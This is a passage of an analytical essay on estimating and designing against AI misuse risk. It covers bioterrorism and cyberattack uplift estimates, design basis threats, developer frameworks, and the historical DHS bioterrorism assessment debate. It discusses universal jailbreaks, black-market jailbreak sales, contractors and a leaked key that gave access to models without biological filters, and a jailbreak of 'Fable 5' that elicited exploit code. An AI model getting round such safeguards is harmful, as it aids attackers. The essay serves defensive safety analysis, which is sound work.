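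The same calculation can also include measures outside the assistant. Clymer and colleagues point out that making society more resilient reduces the damage from each successful attack, or the chance that an attack succeeds with or without AI. If better hospitals halved the deaths per attack, the 50 in the bottom row would fall to 25.

### When the safeguards fail

These figures assume that E(r) stays the same. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the time needed for evasion drops almost to zero and expected deaths rise towards 300. The rise isn't immediate, because the attackers still have months of work to do.

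Clymer and colleagues simulated novices who begin attempts at random times and a jailbreak that at some point makes the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, the risk passed the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak. They assume the developer will improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month of identifying a rising risk, so the response comes in time only if the developer notices the jailbreak within about two months. They therefore want the red team to keep working after release, searching the internet for jailbreaks and even buying them on the black market.

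Both numbers are illustrative. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response time arbitrary and describe the simulation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It also assumes that the jailbreak attracts no new attackers, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is in the news. A month would be far too long if an attacker could do large-scale harm after a few days with the assistant, a problem they leave open.

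### Estimates for bioterrorism

The most detailed public attempt to fill in numbers like these for biology is Righetti's. His report is about lone wolves, by which he means up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, who make a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He multiplies six factors:

expected deaths a year = people with the education and money × chance they could make a known virus in a laboratory × chance they could do it outside one without being stopped × chance they would try that year × chance that a release becomes an epidemic × deaths if it does

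For the inputs he used case studies of past plots, interviews, data on natural epidemics, and a survey of experts and forecasters. He then asked what would happen if AI passed two tests. In one, AI would raise the share of science and engineering graduates who could make an influenza virus in a laboratory by 10 percentage points. In the other, it would help them write attack plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory. These are his central estimates for the factors that change most between groups:

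| Group | People worldwide | Could make a known virus in a laboratory, now and with such AI | Would try in a given year, per million, now and with such AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03, 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01, 0.02 |

The number of people able to carry out such an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises less, from 0.15 to about 1 per cent, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI could also help identify more dangerous viruses, the figure would be about 52,000. These estimates assume AI has no further safeguards.

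The ranges around these figures are very wide. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the 14,000 runs from 1,200 to 305,000. The headline figures also appear to be medians of his simulations, and a few terrible possibilities raise an average far more than a median. If the simulated values follow a roughly lognormal curve, as most of his inputs do, the average is about four times the median. Minimising expected harm requires the average, so the headline figures may be too low for that purpose.

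Six experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the estimates and gave their own. Their medians were a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year, and from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths. These are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before they answered, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Righetti drew on a larger survey, in which Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 (*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*). According to the summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, the median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

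They also asked about safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent with protection against jailbreaks, a ban on releasing the most capable models for download, and compulsory screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. So the experts expected those measures to remove about nine-tenths of the increase. The question combined the measures, so the answer doesn't show how much of that reduction a developer could achieve with its own filters.

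### What happened when somebody measured

Most of the experts thought that AI wouldn't match the virologists on a written test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By the experts' estimates, the risk should then have been 1.5 per cent, but an experiment soon gave them reason to doubt that success on the test implies that much risk.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to work, without human guidance, on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). With numbers this small, the difference is well within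 chance.

The AI group did slightly better on most tasks and generally got further through the steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably helped a little. The improvement fell far short of the 10-point rise in Righetti's scenario, though his test involves a harder virus and allows three months. AI has improved a great deal since, so the trial is better evidence that measuring is useful than of how dangerous AI is today.

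Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 forecasters tried to predict the results before they came out. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group would succeed, about five times the true figure. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40 per cent, and superforecasters the most accurate, with 16 per cent.

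### Estimates for cyberattacks

Cyberattacks have been much more common than bioterrorism, so analysts have more data for the inputs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents nine models built by the nonprofit SaferAI. Each covers a particular combination of attacker, target and method, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states.

The SaferAI team divided each attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and estimated the chance of success at each step assuming AI gives attackers little or no help. Then they asked how the estimates would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task in a test of hacking skill. They repeated this for tasks of increasing difficulty, so that anyone with a new system's test score can look up the corresponding risk.

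The team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. Each had to give 50 estimates for just one attack, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight attacks, the team had a language model play five different experts. On the ransomware attack, the model's probabilities were close to the humans', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large as the model's. The results for the other eight attacks may therefore be much too low.

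Among the seven models in which AI raised the risk, the rise was largest for amateur phishing. None of the four main factors (number of attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) consistently accounted for most of the increase. In the other two models, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, AI seemed to reduce the risk. The team suggests that AI tools may hinder skilled attackers, but also that the language model gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data, which lowers the average. At least part of the reduction is therefore probably an artifact of the method.

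These estimates are based on AI systems from 2025 and leave out safeguards. The team assumed that attackers could use all of the AI's capabilities, because determined people could still jailbreak leading models. They suggest that future versions could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. A developer could estimate that chance from red-team tests like those Clymer and colleagues describe.

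*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) extends the same kind of calculation to cyberattacks and biological weapons. It shows why help with one stage may matter less than it seems. If a plot depends on laboratory work with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, even a perfect plan can't raise the overall chance above one in a thousand. That would change if automated laboratories let AI do the physical work. But the paper gives no values for the number of biological attacks or the harm they would cause, so it doesn't estimate casualties from them.

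### The objection that the inputs are guesses

A reader commenting on Schneier's essay objected that we often have no real probabilities for rare events, and that inventing them is worse than admitting ignorance. The reader's example was the elegant mathematics that banks used to price mortgage securities before the 2008 crash.

Bioterrorism is rare. Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. He estimates that between 3 in a billion and 3 in ten million science and engineering graduates would try to make a virus in a given year (his 90 per cent range). He also notes that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions with similar models.

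Some conclusions hold even if the guesses are wrong, though. If the worked case had one attempt a year instead of ten, expected deaths would fall to 2.5 without AI, 30 with an unprotected assistant and 5 with safeguards. The safeguards would still remove 91 per cent of the uplift, because the number of attempts and the damage per attack multiply every row equally. A developer choosing between two safeguards of similar cost doesn't need to know either number, as long as both safeguards deal with the same kind of attack.

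The developer does need these estimates to decide how much to spend, or whether to release the assistant at all. With one attempt a year, the safeguards are worth about $220 million instead of $2.2 billion. A regulatory limit of 10,000 expected deaths a year would fall well inside Righetti's range of 1,200 to 305,000, so his model couldn't show whether an AI system that matched his scenario was within the limit. Estimates this rough are much more useful for comparing safeguards than for certifying that a system is safe.

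Cautious inputs can make up for some of the ignorance, but the caution compounds. If an analyst chooses five inputs that each double the estimated risk, the result is 32 times too high. An analyst who doesn't keep track of this ends up with a worst-case analysis that looks like a forecast.

People can check guesses once they have written them down. Righetti says the evidence is strongest on how many people have the relevant education and how deadly epidemics are, and weakest on how many people would try and whether the viruses they could make would spread, so researchers can see which estimates most need better evidence. The laboratory trial then measured one of the quantities that forecasters had guessed, and their guesses were far too high.

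Less encouragingly, when 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028 fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, according to Parry and colleagues. Nearly half didn't change their answer. They may have been right, since the definition included laboratory accidents, and AI will be better in 2028 than it was in 2025. But their overall estimates may never have depended much on the details, in which case correcting the details won't improve the estimates very quickly.

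### The objection that the model assumes independence

Critics also distrust these models because they treat the probabilities they multiply as independent. How much this matters depends on which probabilities are multiplied.

The expected harm is the same whether or not the attempts are independent. In the worked case with safeguards, five attackers a year persist for 300 days, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of killing 1,000 people. If they succeed or fail independently, the expected toll is 50 deaths, and the chance that two or more succeed is about 1 in 1,000. If all five follow the same recipe, which works for all of them or for none, the expected toll is still 50, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that they all succeed and kill 5,000 people. Anyone especially concerned about the worst years should therefore consider more than the expected toll, as Kaplan and Garrick advised.

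Treating the steps of an attack as unrelated can give the wrong average. Suppose an attack has three steps, and half of all attackers can manage each one. One attacker in eight can manage all three if the skills are unrelated, but half can if the same people have every skill. The SaferAI team dealt with this by asking for the chance of success at each step given success at the step before. For each run of their simulation, they also drew all the inputs from a single expert, so that a pessimistic expert's estimates stayed together.

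The number of people who try an attack may also depend on how easy it is. Clymer and colleagues keep the number of attempts fixed, while Righetti allows for AI making some groups more willing to try. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus, to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 when he raised only the share who would try, to one in a million. They passed 100,000 when he raised both. He warns that leaving out such interactions could lead to a large underestimate.

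A developer can allow for this in the uplift model by using different numbers of attempts with and without safeguards. If the unprotected assistant in the worked case attracted 20 attempts a year instead of 10, the expected toll would be 600 deaths a year. Safeguards that kept the number at 10 would then prevent 550 of those deaths, more than twice as many as before.

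## Designing against a named class of attacker

The number of people who will try an attack is one of the hardest inputs to estimate, but a developer can design safeguards without a precise figure. It first uses rough judgements of who is likely to attack and how much harm they could do to decide which classes of attacker its safeguards have to stop. It then assumes that anyone in those classes will attack as cleverly and persistently as their skill and resources allow.

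If C is the set of classes on the developer's list, it has to show that:

1. expected harm from attackers outside C ≤ r, where r is the most the developer will accept;
2. the safeguards hold against every attack that someone in C could carry out.

In the invented example with three classes, a developer that lists only the casual and committed attackers can meet the second condition with the 100-hour safeguard. To meet the first, it must also accept the risk from the persistent attacker or show that somebody else will deal with that person.

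### The design basis threat

For decades, nuclear regulators have used a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers that a plant's guards, fences and alarms must be able to defeat. Under guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, a government first assesses who might steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant, drawing on intelligence and past attacks. Officials then decide which of these people the plant's operator must be ready for and list those attackers' attributes, such as their number, weapons, vehicles, skills, knowledge of the plant, willingness to die and help from insiders.

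The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's published rule describes well-trained attackers who are "willing to kill or be killed". They know which equipment to destroy, and they have automatic weapons, explosives and an accomplice inside the plant. The commission keeps the exact number of attackers secret. The rule contains no probabilities. At least once every three years, a team trained to play the attackers stages a mock assault on each plant to test whether the guards would defeat them.

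The commission has revised the description several times after attacks. In February 1993 a man drove his car through the gate of the Three Mile Island plant, and terrorists set off a truck bomb under the World Trade Center. The next year the commission added vehicle bombs. After September 2001 it ordered plants to prepare for more attackers, better weapons and larger bombs. A 2007 rule added attacks by several groups at once, bombs delivered by boat, and cyberattacks.

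Nuclear plant operators don't have to defend against every attacker. A 1967 rule excuses them from protecting a plant against an "enemy of the United States", a task it leaves to the armed forces. In 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also declined to make operators defend against hijacked airliners, which it left to the military and the aviation authorities. In 2009 it required the designers of new reactors to show that their buildings could withstand the impact of a large airliner.

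Factors other than likelihood also affect where the line falls. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the commission had rewritten the threat after 2001. It found the process generally logical, but it also found that the commission's staff had removed some weapons from their draft after the industry objected, and that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat. If a regulator leaves out a weapon because guards couldn't defeat it, the omission is no evidence about whether terrorists will use that weapon.

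### Fixed rules and probabilities in other industries

Safety engineers in other fields also combine probability estimates with requirements that apply regardless of probability. Under American and European rules for airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours. European rules also prohibit designs in which any single failure could cause such a disaster, however improbable that failure is. This protects passengers if the estimate is wrong. An engineer who wrongly calculates that a valve will almost never stick must still design the aircraft to survive a stuck valve.

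Reactor designers must show that the emergency cooling would be sufficient if the largest coolant pipe suddenly broke and one more component failed at the same time. They also estimate the probability of every accident sequence they can identify, and American regulators compare the total with a benchmark of one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has said since 1995 that these estimates should complement its fixed requirements.

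Engineers have long records of how often valves and pipes fail, and those failures aren't deliberate. Regulators have no such records for saboteurs, who can look for the weakest point and attack it. This is a good reason to rely more heavily on fixed requirements for sabotage than for equipment failure.

### The attackers in company policies

AI developers mostly define classes of attacker by skill and resources. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a threshold at meaningful help for "novices", people with a basic relevant technical background, who want to make a known biological or chemical weapon. A higher threshold covers help that would let an expert develop a highly dangerous new weapon. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold at help to "low to medium resourced actors" that would add expected harm on a severe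 scale. Because DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, applying it requires judging how many people would use the help, whereas a model could cross OpenAI's lower threshold even if hardly any novices wanted a weapon.

The AI Security Institute lets developers choose which class of attacker to design against. Under the institute's principles, a developer names its attackers, describes its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans further checks after release, and then justifies the whole argument. A developer could follow every step while assuming a very weak attacker, but a reader would be able to see that assumption.

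Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) distinguishes two classes of attacker: individuals or small groups with limited resources who want to make a known weapon, and moderately resourced teams, perhaps including experts, who want to make a new and deadlier one. For the stronger class, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry meet a higher standard, under which even well-funded and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably.

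Anthropic uses a different list for people who might steal a model's weights, the trained numbers needed to run a copy of it. The list in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, includes criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar means, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the weights. According to its record of policy changes, Anthropic widened the exclusion of insiders on 14 May 2025, the same month it announced that Opus 4 had the required protections. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

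Anthropic and the nuclear regulators leave out state attackers for different reasons. The owner of a nuclear plant can ignore an enemy army because another army will deal with it. Anthropic leaves out state programmes because it expects tests to confirm that its model wouldn't make them much more dangerous. That argument is reasonable for a weak model, but it becomes less convincing with each improvement. It also doesn't obviously apply to an employee acting alone, who may have no weapons programme to draw on.

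### Why Anthropic puts universal jailbreaks first

Anthropic's argument about ordinary users depends on how long it takes to make a weapon. The biosecurity experts Anthropic consulted in 2025 thought AI would add to the danger mainly by helping with long processes that need repeated advice. Anthropic therefore concentrates on preventing universal jailbreaks, because someone who gets one useful answer and then a series of refusals will struggle to finish a project that takes months. Its strongest safeguards often stop people learning the chemical formula for sarin, but they aren't designed for that purpose.

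In February 2026 Anthropic set out the ways an attacker might get that sustained help. It thought the most likely was a jailbreak that anyone could find with an internet search. It considered attackers less likely to discover a jailbreak themselves, buy one, misuse an account that Anthropic has exempted from the filters, or steal the weights. Anthropic thought a purchase unlikely because the seller would have to avoid every buyer who might report the jailbreak for Anthropic's reward of up to $45,000, and the attacker would have to be among the remaining buyers and risk being caught.

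Anthropic had predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If such days came at that rate and were evenly spread, an attacker who needed help on 100 separate days would take 500 to 1,000 days to get it. An attacker who needed only one good session to write a complete plan would wait ten days at most. Anthropic isn't sure whether one session could be enough, though it thinks sustained help is far more useful. If Anthropic is wrong about that, brief or narrow jailbreaks deserve much more attention than they get.

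The prediction was largely accurate. As of February, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak against the upgraded filters it introduced in May 2025. It had taken longer than it hoped to fix the universal jailbreaks that testers reported privately.

Likelihood also influences which weapons Anthropic worries about. Anthropic concentrates on diseases that could cause a pandemic, because the expected harm is substantial even if few people try to use them. Once it has chosen the weapon, the attacker and the route, it works more like a security engineer. More than 100 hackers a month look for universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic tries to fix each one they find without first estimating how many terrorists would have used it.

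Anthropic treated the stronger class, teams developing new weapons, differently. As of February, it hadn't extended its filters to cover all the help such a team might want, because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet help one enough. It also worried that broader filters would hold back useful research in the life sciences, and wasn't sure that any way of making the risk very low would justify the downsides for society.

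By August it had estimated that risk, as the blogger thezvi (2026) describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It gave each capable group a 1 to 10 per cent chance of attempting a new weapon far worse than Covid-19, each attempt a 1 to 10 per cent chance of success, and each successful weapon a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade of being used. Multiplied together, these give between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each group. thezvi reports totals of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such groups would produce.

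Thezvi thinks several of these figures are too low. Anthropic's own account of secret state weapons programmes suggests that attempts are already under way, and dangerous organisms have escaped by accident before. He also objects to the assumption that AI can't help well-resourced groups much with known weapons, since making a feasible task a lot easier still matters. The numbers show where the two sides differ, though not who is right. If the chance of an attempt were 50 per cent instead of 10, the upper total would rise from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 10.

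The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) recounts Anthropic's biggest known mistake, which was unrelated to these estimates. The August report disclosed that about 50,000 outside contractors had used Anthropic's models without the biological filters for eleven months. Many of the firms that hired them had no screening that could stop even the weaker class of attacker, and Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job there. In February, while this was still going on, Anthropic carefully discussed exemptions for vetted customers but did not consider the contractors.

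Anthropic searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it still changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It said that finding this gap made other unknown gaps more likely. Its description of the attackers was good enough, but it had missed a way in.

### Matching access to attackers: Mythos and Fable

Developers can also reduce the number of possible attackers by limiting who may use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyberdefenders and providers of critical software. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but a criminal who wanted its help had to bypass the restriction, for example by getting into one of those organisations or stealing access.

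According to The Next Web, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks that key also gave access to Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic fixed the flaw the day it learned of it. Restricting access had greatly reduced the number of potential misusers, but Anthropic still had to consider everyone who could obtain a key.

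In June Anthropic made the same level of ability available to the public. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Trusted partners could use Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity filters lifted. Everyone could use Fable 5, which passed requests about hacking and most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic expected attackers to try hard to get round the filters because cybercrime is profitable. In more than 1,000 hours, outside testers competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic aimed to make any remaining jailbreak so slow and costly that the company could catch the attacker before large-scale use.

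For biology, Anthropic now assumed a stronger attacker. It was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, partly because well-resourced groups might want the model's help with very risky research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also mentions states that probably maintain weapons programmes, and attackers who can disguise dangerous work as ordinary science. Filters that could stop such attackers also blocked students, doctors and patients. In August Anthropic narrowed the filters, which in its tests cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Fable 5 still did not help with virology, toxicology or designing molecules, so professional biologists needed special access.

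A risk analyst could fairly complain that Anthropic inconvenienced a great many people before working out how much protection its filters gave them. Anthropic answers that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while it refined the filters. Both arguments weigh benefits against drawbacks, and a developer still has to do that even if it assumes a clever attacker.

### What counts as a failure

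Whether a jailbreak counts as a serious failure depends on exactly what the safeguards are required to prevent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak that led to the model's suspension in June. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic called the jailbreak minor because it found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming more often.

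Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, described the safeguards as meant to ensure that nobody could use Fable 5 to create cyberattacks, and pointed out that someone had bypassed them within days. He is right that they failed if they had to prevent all help with cyberattacks, but the evidence favours Anthropic if they only had to prevent help that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. People therefore have to agree on what the attacker must not be able to get, as well as who the attacker is.

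Soon after the model's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily attackers could find it. The scale combines the two approaches: the first two scores concern what an attacker could do, and the other two concern how soon somebody might do it. A jailbreak that only a trusted tester knows can score zero for ease of discovery, though a cryptographer who follows Kerckhoffs's principle would give no credit for secrecy. Anthropic's staff can raise the final rating if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

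The scale compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is a model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, a jailbreak that made a model reveal it would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak scores zero. OpenAI's biological threshold instead uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's method is better for deciding whether one jailbreak gives an attacker anything new. But if several companies use it, each can argue that its own model adds little to what the others' models already offer, while the danger the models pose together keeps growing.

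### Models that nobody can recall

Zhang's taxonomy, proposed in August 2026, is meant for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Specifying its six attributes, from technical sophistication to time horizon, would show how vague labels like "a novice" are. That label could mean a chemistry student with a free weekend or a group with a rented laboratory and plenty of time, and a safeguard that stops the student may do nothing to stop the group.

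Open weights change several of those attributes. A developer can't ban someone who runs the model on their own hardware, so the attacker can keep trying for years and use methods invented after the release. The attacker may also need little technical skill, because one expert can train the safeguards out of a copy and post it online for everyone else. Anthropic warned in 2025 that its tests of safeguards might be impossible to pass for a model with released weights, because further training would probably remove the safeguards easily.

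The developer of a hosted model might reasonably design against novices working alone for a few months. The developer of an open model has to consider what those novices could do with the best modified copy that anyone is likely to share. OpenAI therefore tested gpt-oss against a well-funded expert, even though most people who downloaded the model would not fit that description. The developer of an open model also has to choose the right class of attacker the first time, because it can't correct copies already in circulation.

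### Whether the compromise settles the dispute

When evaluators name the class of attacker a safeguard must stop, such as novices, they can assume that its members will use any trick within their means. They then don't have to estimate the chance that a novice will think of a particular trick. A filter meant to stop amateurs also doesn't have to fail the test just because a state intelligence service could beat it. The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues, which covers only novices, also depends on limiting the class of attacker in this way.

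The argument over likelihood then becomes an argument over which attackers the named class should include. A security engineer can object that the developer has left out the attackers who could do the most damage, and a risk analyst can object that it is spending too much on cunning novices who barely exist. To answer them, the developer has to estimate how many attackers of each kind there are, what they can do and how much harm they could cause. The worst-case approach was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary. More capable attackers outside the class also still pose a risk, whether or not anyone has taken responsibility for it.

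The line between classes of attacker is also unstable, because AI supplies some of the skills that define them. Suppose a developer protects a model against people with a basic technical education and assumes that experts need no help. A better model may let the first group do what only experts could do before. The developer then has to describe attackers by what they can do with the model, and that description goes out of date with each release.

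Defenders of the compromise reply that people can at least check and revise a named class. The nuclear regulators added truck bombs after truck bombings. Anthropic corrected its February rating, and gave Fable 5 broader biological safeguards when it became more worried about well-resourced groups. Its investigators also learn about real attackers from the accounts they catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations they disrupted in seven areas, including biological misuse, between December 2025 and August 2026. A developer that has written "novices with a few months" can compare that description with the people it finds, which it couldn't do if it had promised only "robust" safeguards.

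This reply is strong for hosted models, as long as the people doing the revising can't make the test easier whenever they are about to fail it. On 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Fable 5, Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" the stronger class of attacker, while the new one, according to The Next Web, covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic judged at launch that Mythos 5 was below the threshold for new weapons, and in its August report it accepted that its models might significantly help the relevant attackers without crossing the new threshold.

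There may be good reasons for the new wording, since "significant" help is hard to measure and might include saving someone an afternoon of library research. Anthropic also made its safeguards stricter that June. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient for the company. Anthropic writes its own thresholds, whereas American nuclear operators have to persuade a regulator to change the design basis threat. Even so, auditors criticised that regulator for listening to the operators too closely. Since April 2026 an independent trust that oversees Anthropic has had the power to order an outside review of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web noted in August that the trust had not yet asked for one.

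## Whether probabilities can describe attackers who adapt

An analyst who puts a probability on an attacker's next move must treat the attacker's decision as partly a matter of chance. Critics doubt that such probabilities mean much, because attackers can study the defence and change their plans after the analyst has finished. American risk analysts argued about this most fully between 2006 and 2011, over how to assess bioterrorism.

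### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

Earlier studies of bioterrorism concentrated on unlikely, worst-case disasters and usually gave little or no thought to what real adversaries wanted or could do, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). In 2004 a presidential directive called for regular assessments to guide spending on biodefence. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished its first in 2006, ranking 28 pathogens and toxins by the deaths expected from each.

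DHS borrowed its method from engineers who estimate the risk of reactor accidents. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, part of a review published in 2008, explains the method. DHS drew an event tree, a diagram that divides an attack into steps, with a branch for each possible outcome of each step. The tree had 17 steps, including the terrorists' choice of target and pathogen, the production and transport of the pathogen, and several chances for the authorities to intervene. Experts estimated the probability of each branch. A computer multiplied the probabilities along each path, then multiplied the result by the deaths that path would cause. A typical path might have a probability of one in ten billion and lead to tens of thousands of deaths.

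DHS therefore treated a terrorist's choice of anthrax over plague much as a reactor engineer treats a valve that may stick. At DHS's request, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, set up a committee to review the assessment. The committee called this approach to terrorists' choices a fundamental problem and argued that, in a problem this complex, the chance of terrorists making a particular choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

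Suppose scientists discovered that one of the 28 agents was far deadlier than anyone had thought. DHS would raise its estimate of the deaths from an attack with that agent, but not the probability in its tree that terrorists would choose it. The committee also expected every probability in the tree to change after a first attack, so the assessment would be out of date when the government most wanted to consult it. The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

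Five members of the committee, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), made the case more simply in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They imagined experts using the same method before September 2001. The experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to airliners as a weapon. Multiplying these together and then by the number of deaths would have produced a very small number, and the government would have dismissed the risk. This argument is weaker than the one about the deadlier agent, because almost any attack is improbable when described in enough detail, and the total risk from all the ways of attacking a city can still be large. The method's main problem is that the probabilities stay the same when the attackers' reasons change.

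### How DHS defended attack probabilities

In its response to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) denied that it had ignored terrorists' intelligence. Its experts had considered the terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities, and at a meeting in 2007 a committee member had defended this approach as reasonable.

DHS also objected to the committee's alternatives, in which terrorists always choose whatever will do the most damage. It called this worst-case planning. A biological attack has many steps whose effects are hard to foresee, and even the US government, with years of sophisticated modelling, couldn't always predict the results. A terrorist's decision depends on the damage the terrorist expects, and DHS had no data on that.

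In the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the committee had more or less conceded the point about worst cases. It described one of its models as very conservative because the defender must prepare for the worst possible attacks, and added, "that is what good management does".

DHS was right that real terrorists don't have perfect foresight. But an expert who considers a terrorist's aims and then writes down "20 per cent" hasn't recorded how that probability would change if the government bought more vaccine, which anyone using the assessment to decide on the purchase would need to know.

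DHS commissioned a poll of seven prominent risk analysts and sent the results with its response. Five of them, including John Garrick, who co-wrote the 1981 definition of risk, agreed that event trees and probabilities are useful for terrorism. The other two had reservations about relying on these methods alone and wanted to add others. According to the papers attached to DHS (2008), the seven were not necessarily familiar with the 2006 assessment, so the poll supports the general approach more than DHS's use of it.

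Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who ran the poll, also wrote a short defence of the approach. In 2010 they and three colleagues, one of whom had managed the assessment for DHS, published a fuller version as *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They took the expected loss as a useful first indicator of risk:

risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequence

This has much the same structure as the formulas for AI misuse, which multiply attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage. Ezell and colleagues accepted that the probability of an attack depends on the defences, but replied that every probability, whether of a terrorist attack or an earthquake, depends on what the analyst currently knows. They argued that the analyst should estimate the probabilities from today's defences and intelligence about terrorists, then estimate them again when the defences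 change.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that terrorists will fire a missile at an airliner, a 50 per cent chance that they will hit it, and 200 people on board. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 10 a year. Equipment that halves the chance of a hit cuts this to 5. If the equipment also deters half of the attackers, expected deaths fall to 2.5. But if those attackers bomb a railway station instead, with a 50 per cent chance of killing 100 people, they add 2.5 deaths and bring the total back to 5. An analyst who reassesses only the risk to airliners would report that the equipment saves 7.5 lives a year, when it saves 5.

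Reassessment can work, but the analyst has to repeat it for every defence being considered and every target attackers might switch to. DHS's tree needed thousands of probabilities for each pathogen. Asking experts to revise them for each defence DHS might buy would have been a huge job, and the experts would still have needed some theory of how terrorists choose.

### Estimates that attackers can use

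Gerald Brown, a member of the National Research Council's committee, and the risk analyst Tony Cox thought Ezell and colleagues had missed a basic difference between terrorists and earthquakes. Their 2011 paper, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, begins with estimates that stop being true because attackers know about them.

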